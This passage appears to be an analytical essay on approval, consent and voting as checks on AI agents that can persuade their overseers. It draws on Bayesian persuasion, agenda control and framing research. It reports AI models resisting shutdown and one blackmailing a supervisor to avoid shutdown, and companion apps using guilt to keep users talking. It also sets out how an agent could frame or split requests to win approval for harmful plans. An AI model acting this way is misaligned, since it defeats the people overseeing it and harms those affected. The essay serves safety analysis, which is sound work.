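# Human approval, consent and votes as limits on persuasive AI

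## What an approval requirement does and what it takes for granted

An approval requirement lets an AI agent carry out a plan only if a particular person or group, the approver, says yes. An AI agent is a system that not only answers questions but also acts through software, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Similar rules are much older than AI. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, a board often needs the shareholders', and some governments cannot change a constitution without a referendum. Developers use approval requirements because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should not do, but a person can look at each proposal as it arrives. However, the agent usually prepares the proposal. If it can also shape what the approver believes, the answer may depend more on the agent's presentation than on the plan's merits.

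### Approval, consent and votes

In the simplest kind of approval, whoever is in charge of an agent approves its actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agents have three settings. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, which the user then makes. At "approve", the agent makes changes itself but needs the user's confirmation before it submits any workflow or alters anything outside the user's project folders. At "autopilot", it acts without asking. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, used to resemble the "approve" setting. By default, it asked before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company changed this default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers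 in August 2026. An automated check now reviews each action, and Claude Code asks the user mainly when the check has blocked something and it cannot find another way to proceed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey that also examined five commercial agents, found that these products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

Approval can cover one action or a whole plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be permissible in isolation and still complete something the user had forbidden. Approving actions one at a time cannot reveal this. People also seem to treat the two kinds of request differently. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests about single actions but reject 39% of plans. The rule is therefore easier to defend when people approve a whole plan,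 because they at least have a chance to see where the actions lead.

Consent is a yes given beforehand by someone whose rights or interests the plan affects. An approver doesn't have to be someone the plan affects. For example, a laboratory manager can approve an analysis of patients' records, but only the patients can consent to it. A vote combines many people's answers into one decision by a counting rule. The decision also binds those who voted no, so a majority can authorise a plan that some of the people it affects never consented to. Under majority rule, an agent seeking a yes needs to persuade only a majority of the voters.

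### A yes before the act and a yes after it

Ratification is approval that gives authority to an act already done, or to a decision someone else has already drafted. The legal idea comes from the law of agency, in which an agent acts for another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's Restatement of that law defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which makes the act count as if the agent had had authority all along. A principal can authorise an agent in advance in quite general terms, without knowing the details of each deal. But DeMott explains in *Ratification* that to ratify an act, the principal must know all the material facts and assent to something specific. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, likewise asks for a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant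 events.

The law has reason to be stricter about approval given after the act, because refusing then has different consequences. Refusing beforehand normally leaves things as they were. Refusing afterwards leaves the principal with whatever the act has already caused, and DeMott notes that a principal may ratify only to avoid the greater loss that refusing would bring. Waiting can also help the principal, who has seen how the market moved in the meantime and can accept or decline with that knowledge, like the holder of an option. But an agent that acts first and asks later has changed the status quo, meaning what happens if the principal refuses, without having to persuade anyone.

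### Persuasion leaves the rule intact

An agent can defeat an approval requirement by ignoring it, forging approval, or coercing or persuading the approver. Of these methods, only persuasion follows the procedure.

An AI system breaks an approval requirement if it acts without approval or continues after approval is refused. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), discusses a test of a related case, an order to stop. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) still managed to answer further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad is wary of reading much into this, with some justification. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the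 behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down, so some of the apparent defiance may have been confusion about the instruction.

Forging an approval means producing one that the approver never gave, for instance by altering the record of what the user has allowed. *PegasusAI Studio* guards against a similar problem by requiring its agents to always ask before writing to their own configuration files, because such a change could affect which later actions need permission.

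Coercion yields a real answer, but the approver gives it under threat. Thorstad recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

When an agent persuades, the approver sees the request, believes what the agent has led them to believe, and says yes. Because the approval is genuine, authentication, access controls and tamper-proof records, which help against forgery and disobedience, do not flag it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research in which a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Persuasion here ranges from honest argument through selective emphasis to lies, and people disagree about where manipulation begins. Treaty law distinguishes some of these cases.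 The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), has separate articles on error, fraud and the corruption of a state's representative.

### Three plans and two descriptions

An invented example shows how much the description of a plan can matter. An agent may propose one of three plans and may ask for approval only once. Plan S is safe, plan D is doubtful, and plan H would harm the approver. By the agent's own objective, S is worth 1, D is worth 3, H is worth 10, and a refusal is worth 0. The agent proposes the plan with the highest expected value, which is the plan's worth multiplied by the probability of approval.

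| Plan | Worth to the agent | Chance of a yes, neutral description | Expected value | Chance of a yes, agent's description | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (safe) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| D (doubtful) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| H (harmful) | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 6.00 |

If someone neutral describes the plans, the agent does best to propose S. The approver would mistakenly let H through one time in twenty, but those odds are too low for the agent to propose it. Most of the rule's protection comes from this deterrence, which the approver never sees. If the agent writes the descriptions, it does best to propose H, which then goes ahead 60% of the time. These descriptions narrow the gaps in acceptability between the plans, but the approver still finds S more acceptable than D, and D more acceptable than H.

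Far less persuasion would have been enough to change the agent's choice. With S and D described neutrally, H becomes the best proposal once its chance of approval passes 9.5%, since 0.095 × 10 equals the 0.95 that S offers. A seemingly small lapse in the approver's judgement, raising that chance from 5% to 10%, therefore takes H from never happening to happening one time in ten. More generally, the agent prefers proposing H to proposing S whenever the ratio of H's chance of approval to S's exceeds the ratio of S's value to H's, which here is one tenth. The more the agent stands to gain from the harmful plan, the less persuasion it needs to make proposing that plan worthwhile.

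### The argument that the rule fails

The example is one instance of a general argument with four premises:

1. The rule binds the agent only through the approver's answer.
2. The agent influences what the approver believes and what the approver is asked.
3. The agent chooses that influence to get a yes.
4. For harmful plans too, some influence available to the agent gets a yes.

The conclusion is that the rule does not stop the agent from carrying out harmful plans.

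To see why the conclusion follows, let V(x) be the worth of plan x to the agent, and let p(x, m) be the probability that the approver says yes to x after the agent has exerted influence m, which covers everything from the choice of facts to the wording of the question. Since only the answer binds the agent, it looks for the plan and the influence that maximise p(x, m) × V(x). For each plan, the most effective m gives the highest achievable probability of approval, q(x). The agent then proposes the plan with the largest q(x) × V(x). If premise 4 holds in full, q(x) equals 1 for every plan, including harmful ones, so the agent picks the plan with the largest V(x), just as it would with no approval rule. The argument assumes that the agent's objective favours some harmful plan; an agent that already ranks S highest will propose S with or without an approver.

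Premise 2 is the easiest to support, because existing systems give the agent a say by design. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal assistant whose permission requests include the tool's name, the proposed inputs and a "contextual rationale" for the action. An approver would struggle without this rationale, since a bare command often means little to someone who has not followed the work. Influence can also continue after the first request. Dylan Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports on a study of 72 consultants who tried to check the output of GPT-4, now an old model, during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely it defended its answers. Neither that finding nor premise 3 requires a plan to deceive, because it is enough that training or design has favoured whatever presentation tends to win approval.

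The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the premise most likely to be only partly true. In the example, H's ceiling is 0.60, so the weakened rule still stops H four times in ten and reduces the agent's expected gain to 6, from 10 without a rule. A lower ceiling would limit the agent much more. If the agent could raise approval of H to only 0.20, proposing H would be worth 2.0, less than the 2.4 from proposing D, so the agent would propose D. With any ceiling below 0.24, the agent would never propose H, even though it writes every description.

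The ceilings also have to differ between plans. Suppose the agent, at its most persuasive, could get approval 60% of the time for each of S, D and H. The approver would still refuse often, but would refuse safe plans as readily as harmful ones, and the agent would lose nothing by aiming for H. Refusals alone are therefore poor evidence that a rule works. The rule's effectiveness depends on how steeply approval falls as plans get worse, even when the agent has done its best to sell each one. That depends on the people and procedures involved and cannot be determined by logic alone.

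The other premises can fail too. Premise 1 fails if the agent has its own reasons to avoid harm, because then the answer is not the only thing constraining it. Having a neutral party write the request would weaken premise 2. Approval-directed agents are an attempt to change the agent's goal, by having it pick the action it expects the approver to rate highest.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

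A shutdown button raises the same problem in reverse, because the agent may continue unless a person intervenes. An agent that does better by its own measure if it keeps running can defeat the button by disabling it or by talking the person out of pressing it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

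*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a future chatbot that its developers have trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. For the user to be in control, the chatbot must stop when told to, and it must not inappropriately influence the user's decision to tell it. A chatbot that obeys every instruction could still fail the second condition by manipulating the user into never telling it to stop. Some companion apps already do a mild version of this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that popular companion apps used emotional tactics, such as appeals to guilt, in 37% of their replies to 1,200 farewells. In the paper's experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, even though users could have left at any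 moment. Staying a little longer in a chat is a much smaller concession than leaving a dangerous system running.

Soares and colleagues doubt that penalising manipulation would prevent it, because an agent that still gains from changing its programmers' minds would have an incentive to look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build a system in which the incentive never arises. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets a similar aim for the model's character. Under it, the model may object openly, even strongly, but should influence the people overseeing it only by legitimate means and should not resist when they decide to stop it. An agent that reliably behaved this way would make premise 3 false, because although it might still argue for plan H, it would not choose its words by how likely they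 were to win approval.

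## How far selected information can move a rational approver

According to Premise 4, even a harmful plan can be presented in some way that wins approval. This seems least plausible when the approver reasons flawlessly, knows what the persuader wants and never hears a lie. Economists have worked out that what a persuader can still achieve in that case by choosing which facts come to light has a definite limit, which can be surprisingly high.

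### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge only wants to be right and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both start out believing that probability is 30%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must report all the results, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

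The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. A blood group test can work this way, since it always matches the culprit but also matches many other people. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge correctly works out that an incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt, and convicts, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

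The general limit follows from one property of correct reasoning. Averaged over everything the approver might learn, her belief afterwards must equal her belief beforehand. If she could predict that the evidence would raise it, she should have raised it already. Let p be the probability she starts with that a yes is the right answer, let t be the threshold at which she says yes, with t above p, and let a be the chance that she ends up saying yes. Her belief is at least t whenever she says yes and at least 0 whenever she says no, so:

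p ≥ a × t + (1 − a) × 0, and therefore a ≤ p/t.

For the judge, p/t is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. To reach this limit, the persuader must leave the approver believing that the plan is good with probability exactly t when she says yes, and certain that it is bad when she says no. Good plans then always pass, and bad plans pass with probability [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − t)/t], which is three in seven in the prosecutor's case.

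So approval falls as plans look worse. If the approver's threshold is 0.5, a plan she gives a 5% chance of being acceptable can be approved at most 10% of the time. But this limit takes her starting belief p as given, and an agent that has worked with her for months may have shaped that too.

### What the approver gains

The hearing doesn't make the judge right more often. If she acquitted everyone without a hearing, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants in every 100. After hearing the prosecutor, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones, so she is still right about 70. The hearing replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. The judge is indifferent to this change, but the innocent defendants, who are not asked for their consent, would object to it.

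The judge doesn't lose anything either, because a rational approver can always disregard what she hears. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, those people are probably not fully rational. They also note that the judge would gain from even a little extra information after an incriminating result, since that result leaves her exactly at her threshold for convicting. She could get that information from a check of her own or from a rival persuader.

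If the judge raises her threshold for conviction to a 0.9 probability of guilt, the limit falls to 0.3/0.9, or one third, and nine in ten of the people she convicts are guilty.

| Per 300 defendants (90 guilty, 210 innocent) | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 | 210 (70%) |
| Prosecutor's best investigation, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 90 | 210 (70%) |
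| Prosecutor's best investigation, threshold 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 290 (97%) |
| Perfect investigation | 90 | 0 | 300 (100%) |

Whether the judge is better off depends on why she chose 0.9. If she thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, 0.9 is her break-even point. The 10 wrongful convictions are then as bad to her as the 90 wrongful acquittals they replaced, so she has again gained nothing. But if she considers the two errors equally bad, she gains by demanding more proof than she needs to justify convicting, and her errors fall from 90 to 10.

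It is hard for an approver to keep demanding more certainty than her own preferences require. Faced with an 80% chance of guilt, a judge who weighs the two errors equally would rather convict, and a prosecutor who expects her to give in will supply no more evidence than he needs to. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) points out that she may do better to hand the decision to someone stricter. In the extreme case, an approver who can bind herself to refuse whenever any doubt remains forces the persuader to reveal everything. In practice, some doubt usually remains, and an approver who demands more certainty than any available test can give will refuse good plans too.

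The threshold also affects what an agent proposes. In the earlier example of three plans, the agent preferred the harmful plan H to the safe plan S once H's chance of approval passed 9.5%. Suppose that 30% of the plans that look like H are in fact acceptable, and that the agent designs the test. A plan that is actually harmful then passes 43% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, but just under 5% of the time at 0.9. The agent would propose H to the lenient approver and S to the strict one, provided that S still passes 95% of the time. (If the agent starts proposing H more often, the 30% itself falls, and an approver who keeps track of results should become harder to persuade.)

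Some experimental evidence suggests that persuaders reveal more information when the threshold is higher. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, turned the prosecutor's problem into a game for students. A ball came from an urn with one red and two blue balls, so p was 1/3. One player chose how messages would depend on the ball's colour and earned $2 whenever the other guessed red. The guesser earned $2 for being right, so t was 1/2. An extra treatment, reported in Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, paid the guesser only 67 cents for a correct guess of red, which raised t to 3/4. The researchers measured how informative the messages were by the gap between an ideal guesser's average beliefs when the ball was red and when it was blue. The gap rose from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the rise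 from 0.25 to 0.63 that theory predicted.

### When the approver misjudges the evidence

The limit protects only an approver who knows how the persuader selected the evidence. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs his investigation twice, with independent results, and shows the judge an incriminating result if he gets one. An innocent defendant escapes only if both attempts clear him, which happens (4/7)², or about a third, of the time. If the judge still thinks there was a single attempt, she convicts 77 defendants in 100, well above the limit of 60. She judges only 53 of the 100 correctly, fewer than the 70 she would get right by acquitting everyone. If the prosecutor made enough secret attempts, she would convict nearly everyone and be right about 30% of the time.

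A judge who knew about the second attempt would put the chance of guilt at 39% and acquit. The persuader can still succeed by switching to a more accurate test. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies an approver who knows that the persuader may be hiding results but not how many tests there were. In its example, a product is good with probability 1/2 and the buyer needs 3/4, so the seller can make a sale at most two thirds of the time. The number of tests the seller can run is one with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. The seller picks a test that a bad product passes only 20% of the time, repeats it as often as possible, and shows a single pass if there is one. Taken at face value, a pass would mean an 83% chance that the product is good. The buyer lowers this to exactly 75% to account for possible hidden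 failures, and buys. The seller therefore still makes a sale two thirds of the time.

This is an equilibrium, meaning neither side would gain by acting differently, though there may be others. It requires that the persuader can always run at least one test and that the approver has some response the persuader likes no better than the usual outcomes. If the persuader simply wants a yes, a refusal is such a response.

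Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, are stricter about what the approver may believe after seeing unexpected evidence, and find that secret testing sometimes does leave the persuader worse off. In their example, the approver can give a low, middle or high answer. Once a public test has earned the middle answer, the persuader is tempted to run another test in private and reveal it only if it goes well. If the approver is unsure enough about how many tests the persuader can run, the persuader falls short of the limit in every equilibrium. In the prosecutor's case, where the answer is yes or no with no middle, the prosecutor can still get the full 60% in some equilibrium. Unreported tests are common enough to matter. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 41% of 4,209 clinical trials required to report to the American drug regulator in 2018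 and 2019 did so within the required year.

Real approvers also make mistakes when they know exactly how the messages work. In a simplified version of the ball game, guessers chose red 57% of the time when the evidence justified it and 11% when it didn't, according to Fréchette and colleagues. The colour of the message swayed them beyond its value as evidence. When the evidence was too weak to justify red, they guessed red after 21% of red messages, compared with 5% of blue ones. About a quarter of the guessers had thresholds within five percentage points of the ideal, while others required too much evidence or too little. Zhou similarly found in *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design* that people respond less strongly than theory predicts.

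Some approvers are too easy to persuade and others too hard, but these errors don't cancel out if the persuader can tell which approvers are which. If a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5 but does so at 0.35, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve rises from 60% to 86%. Experiments, rather than this theory, are needed to establish whether AI systems can find and exploit such approvers.

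### When the persuader can alter the report

The prosecutor can persuade the judge only because he must report what he finds. If he could write any report he liked, he would call every defendant guilty and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption that he must report his findings with real examples, such as American prosecutors' duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused and medical journals' requirement that researchers register trials in advance.

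Suppose instead that the prosecutor can sometimes secretly replace the result with an incriminating one. If he can do this in at most three cases in seven, he can make up for it with a more accurate investigation and still get his 60%. Beyond that point, even a perfect investigation wouldn't convince the judge, and the prosecutor gets no convictions. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that a persuader's success can collapse suddenly like this, and that more scope for tampering can benefit the person being persuaded.

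Tamper-proof records of an AI agent's tests protect an approver who would have believed a false report. But they don't bring the limit below p/t, and they may give a sceptical approver reason to listen to an agent they would otherwise have ignored. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who is free to conceal or lie can never do better against a rational approver than one who isn't, so p/t is the upper limit for both.

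### Evidence the approver can check

A persuader who cannot lie can still withhold information, a situation Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman analysed in 1981. Suppose the approver wants only plans with a safety score of at least 70, and the agent knows the score and can prove it. If the score is 70 or more, the agent proves it and the approver says yes. The approver should therefore take silence to mean that the score is lower, and refuse. When the response is finer-grained than yes or no, such as a price that rises with quality, the same reasoning repeats at each level of quality. The best sellers prove their quality, so buyers infer that a silent seller has something worse. The next best sellers then prove theirs, and so on until only the worst have any reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. The approver ends up as well informed as if she had seen everything, because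 she assumes the worst about whatever the persuader leaves out.

It works less reliably when the persuader can tell part of the truth. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022) revisits the prosecutor example, but here the prosecutor knows the truth in advance and can make only true statements. If defendants differ only in being guilty or innocent, the prosecutor can no longer reach 60%. Any vague statement that got a guilty defendant convicted would also be true of every innocent one, so the prosecutor would use it for all of them.

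But suppose that guilt is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that the judge wants to convict anyone who is at least 70% guilty. The prosecutor can truthfully say "at least 40% guilty" of every defendant who fits that description. Half of them are at least 70% guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and the conviction rate is again 60%. Full unravelling is also an equilibrium, but the worst one for the prosecutor. The judge does better by asking why the prosecutor didn't prove 70% than by accepting the vaguer claim. An approver who reads "most checks passed" in an AI agent's summary could likewise ask why the summary isn't more specific.

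Silence is also harder to interpret when proof takes a lot of money or effort, or when the persuader may have no evidence, because a persuader hiding bad news can look the same as one who is silent for an innocent reason. For example, a missing safety test result is a bad sign if the approver knows that the agent ran the test, but it is much weaker evidence if the approver doesn't know whether the test took place.

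People are often less suspicious of silence than they should be. Fréchette and colleagues review experiments in which people were too trusting of those who disclosed nothing, and field studies in which unravelling failed for restaurant hygiene grades and nutrition labels. Their own experiment still gives a reason to insist on checkable evidence. When persuaders were fully bound by the messages they had planned, guessers received more information if false statements were impossible, although theory predicted no difference.

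### Groups of approvers

Listening cannot leave a lone rational approver worse off on average, but it can leave a group that votes by majority worse off. Alonso and Câmara prove this with a model in which a politician designs a public test of a proposal, and the voters all see the result and reason correctly.

In the paper's simplest example, a proposal would benefit one of three voters and harm the other two, as a reorganisation might help only one of three departments. Nobody knows which voter would benefit. The proposal benefits voter A in state a, B in state b and C in state c. These states are equally likely, and keeping things as they are is worth 0 to everyone.

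| Voter | State a | State b | State c | Expected value before the test | Expected value after "not c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.05 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.05 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 | −0.3 | −1 |

Without information, all three vote no. If they knew the true state, the two losers would vote no. So the politician designs a test that rules out just one of the two false states, chosen at random. If the test rules out c, voters A and B each have an even chance of being the winner, and vote yes. If it rules out a or b, a different pair votes yes for the same reason. The proposal passes every time, and each voter is worse off by 0.3 on average. The voters know how the test works and hear nothing false, but once the result is out, the two who form the majority each expect to gain by voting yes.

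This can happen even among voters who would all agree if they knew the facts. Suppose there is one good state and two bad ones, and everyone agrees on which bad state is worse, but not on how much worse. The politician can win over one majority by mixing good cases with one kind of bad case, and a different majority by mixing them with the other kind. In general, if a proposal needs k votes out of n and would fail without further information, at most k − 1 voters can end up strictly better off. Under simple majority rule, persuasion therefore never benefits a majority, and it makes a majority strictly worse off whenever the politician needs different coalitions to get the most approval.

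Unanimity prevents this harm because everyone has a veto. The departments' proposal would never pass, since the three payoffs sum to −0.9 in every state and cannot all look favourable at once. Requiring more votes also forces the persuader to provide better evidence. Suppose five voters think a plan has a 30% chance of being good, and they would vote yes if that chance rose to 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. If three votes are needed, the persuader must raise the chance to 0.5, so the plan can pass 60% of the time, and half of the plans that pass are good. If all five are needed, the threshold is 0.9, so the plan can pass a third of the time, and 90% of the plans that pass are good. Even the most lenient voter prefers the stricter rule, because the persuader gets every good plan passed under either rule and fewer bad plans pass under the stricter one.

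Alonso and Câmara show that this holds for all voters, whatever their thresholds, if they rank the possible states in the same order and would agree once they knew the truth. If they share only the ranking, a majority still weakly prefers any supermajority rule to a simple majority, provided the proposal would otherwise fail. A voting rule is also easier to stick to than a promise to reject weak evidence. A majority may want to break such a promise once they see a fairly good test result, and the minority would struggle to prove in court that the test was inadequate.

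These results assume that the persuader can produce evidence strong enough for the strictest voter. If no test could persuade that voter, a unanimity rule blocks good proposals along with bad ones. When a majority would approve a proposal without any new information, that majority may reasonably prefer to keep simple majority rule.

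## Control over the question, its wording and the order of votes

The prosecutor could win a conviction only by raising the judge's estimate of guilt, but someone who controls the question can sometimes get a yes without changing any belief about the facts. One method is framing, which changes the answer by describing the same options in different words. Another is agenda control, the power to choose which options people vote on, in what order and against what alternative. The limit p/t doesn't protect against either method, because it limits only how far evidence can move beliefs. Framing works only on people who react to wording, but agenda control works even on approvers who know all the facts and reason flawlessly.

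### Different words for the same options

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. The first programme would let 400 people die, and the second had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

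Later replications of the framing effect have generally found it in the same direction, though often smaller. Part of it may come from how people read the sentences. Someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" believes something different about the outcome from someone who takes it to mean "exactly 200". An agent seeking approval can exploit such readings too. It could truthfully describe the same database change as preserving 94% of the records or as losing 6%.

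Wording also matters when people already have opinions on an issue. Hastings and Cann showed people a ballot measure titled either "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" or "Protect Marriage". According to The Journalist's Resource, about 39% voted yes under the first title and slightly more than 50% under the second, so the title could have decided whether the measure passed. The political scientist Craig Burnett and a co-author ran a similar experiment on two issues they chose because they expected people's views to be hard to change. Burnett says in The Daily Signal's *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* that simple changes to the text still had significant effects. He adds that it is difficult to know when wording has changed the result of a real election.

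Campaigns can weaken these effects considerably. In Burnett's experiment, the wording mattered much less when people also learned which prominent interest groups had endorsed the measures. Access to the full text seems to help less, because few people use it. When a smaller follow-up survey put a link to the full measure directly below the summary, only 6% clicked it. An approver who sees only an agent's own request is like a voter who has read the ballot but heard nothing from either campaign.

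### Official review of the question

The British government originally planned to ask voters, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers Yes and No. The Electoral Commission (2015), the independent body that assesses British referendum questions, recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing the answers with Remain and Leave. People in its research agency's five focus groups and 89 interviews found the original question easy to understand. But some campaigners and members of the public thought it was biased, because it mentioned only remaining and "yes" meant keeping the status quo. The Commission didn't consider the question significantly leading. It was more concerned that people who wanted to leave might not accept a vote to remain as legitimate.

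Polls from 2015 suggest that the wording affected answers as well as perceptions. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* compares two polls, each of which tested different wordings on different parts of its sample. Replacing Yes and No with wording close to the final version cut the pro-EU lead from 18 points to 10 in ICM's poll and from 27 to 18 in ComRes's, though the samples were small and the margins of error large. The polls took place a year before the June 2016 vote, and the wording may have mattered less by then, when people had heard much more from the campaigns. The polls therefore don't establish that the new question produced Leave's win of just under four points.

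The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, requires a referendum question to be clear. The question must not mislead voters or suggest an answer, for instance by mentioning the presumed consequences of a yes or a no. An impartial body should approve the final wording and correct a misleading question before the vote. Voters should also receive a balanced explanation that includes the opposing view, and know what legal effect their answer will have.

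The referendum code calls for a neutral question, with the arguments from both sides in a separate document. A permission request that includes the agent's own rationale would not meet that standard, even if the rationale is useful to the approver.

Reviewing ballot wording helps only if officials act on the review. Before California's 2010 election, a court ordered changes to the ballot text of two propositions, one of which would have overturned the state's global-warming law. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* reports that Fresno County failed to make the changes, so its residents voted on the old wording while the rest of the state voted on the new.

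### What happens after a no

A neutral question can still leave voters with a poor choice. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect, which is the status quo in this model. The officials want the largest budget that will pass.

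Suppose the current budget is 20 and the median voter's ideal budget is 50, so at least half of the voters want 50 or more and at least half want 50 or less. Each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their own ideal. Budgets of 20 and 80 are both 30 away from the median voter's ideal, so she is indifferent between them. Everyone who wants more than 50 prefers 80 to 20. If the median voter says yes when indifferent, any proposal from 20 to 80 passes, and the officials propose 80. All the voters understand what both budgets would mean for them, and a majority would choose 50 over 80, but the ballot offers only 80 or 20.

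If the median voter's ideal budget is m and the status quo q is lower, the largest budget that passes is m + (m − q), or 2m − q. Officials can therefore get a larger budget when the status quo is worse for the median voter.

| Budget if voters say no | Largest budget that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, even though the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how large the new one should be. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a project that they all consider too expensive.

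The model also has the odd implication that a majority of voters may be better off when officials can do some things without their approval. If officials need approval for all spending, rejecting their proposal leaves a budget of 0, so they can get a budget of 100. If they may spend 40 without asking, rejection still leaves 40, so they can get only 60. Similarly, an approver can more easily refuse an AI agent's risky plan if the agent will still do the safe part of the work, and less easily if it has left something half-finished that she cannot easily repair herself.

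Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence that the fallback, meaning what a district can spend without voters' approval, matters in practice. It used to depend on the district's expenditure in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. From 1987 to 1990, a new rule guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

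Agenda-setters can gain even more power when voters are unsure what a proposal contains. The officials stop at 80 because voters would notice and reject 90. Lupia (1992) shows that uncertain voters may have to choose between the status quo and the agenda-setter's favourite policy, however far that policy is from what any of them wants. The agenda-setter has little reason to moderate a proposal if voters cannot see that it is moderate.

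### Combining and splitting questions

Whoever sets the agenda may also decide whether several measures are voted on together or separately. Suppose three departments vote on three changes to a shared computer system. Each change leaves one department worse off by 3 and each of the others better off by 1, and the departments judge every question on its own merits.

| Question | Department A | Department B | Department C | Result |
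|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | Passes 2–1 |
| Change 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | Passes 2–1 |
| Change 3 | +1 | +1 | −3 | Passes 2–1 |
| All three together | −1 | −1 | −1 | Fails 0–3 |

With separate votes, all three changes pass and every department ends up worse off, even though the package would fail unanimously in a single vote. An agent that asks for permission one action at a time can produce the same result.

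Separate votes can also block good packages. If all the signs in the table are reversed, each change helps one department by 3 and hurts each of the others by 1. All three changes fail if voted on separately, although every department would gain if all three passed.

The Venice Commission tells governments not to combine unrelated provisions in one question, because a voter may support one and oppose another. It makes an exception for the total revision of a text such as a constitution. The rule stops an agenda-setter from attaching an unpopular measure to a popular one. But as the departments' votes show, separate questions also need a check on their combined effect.

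### The order of votes

An agenda-setter who can hold several votes in a row may be able to lead a group to almost any outcome. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. One majority may prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how far an agenda-setter can exploit such cycles.

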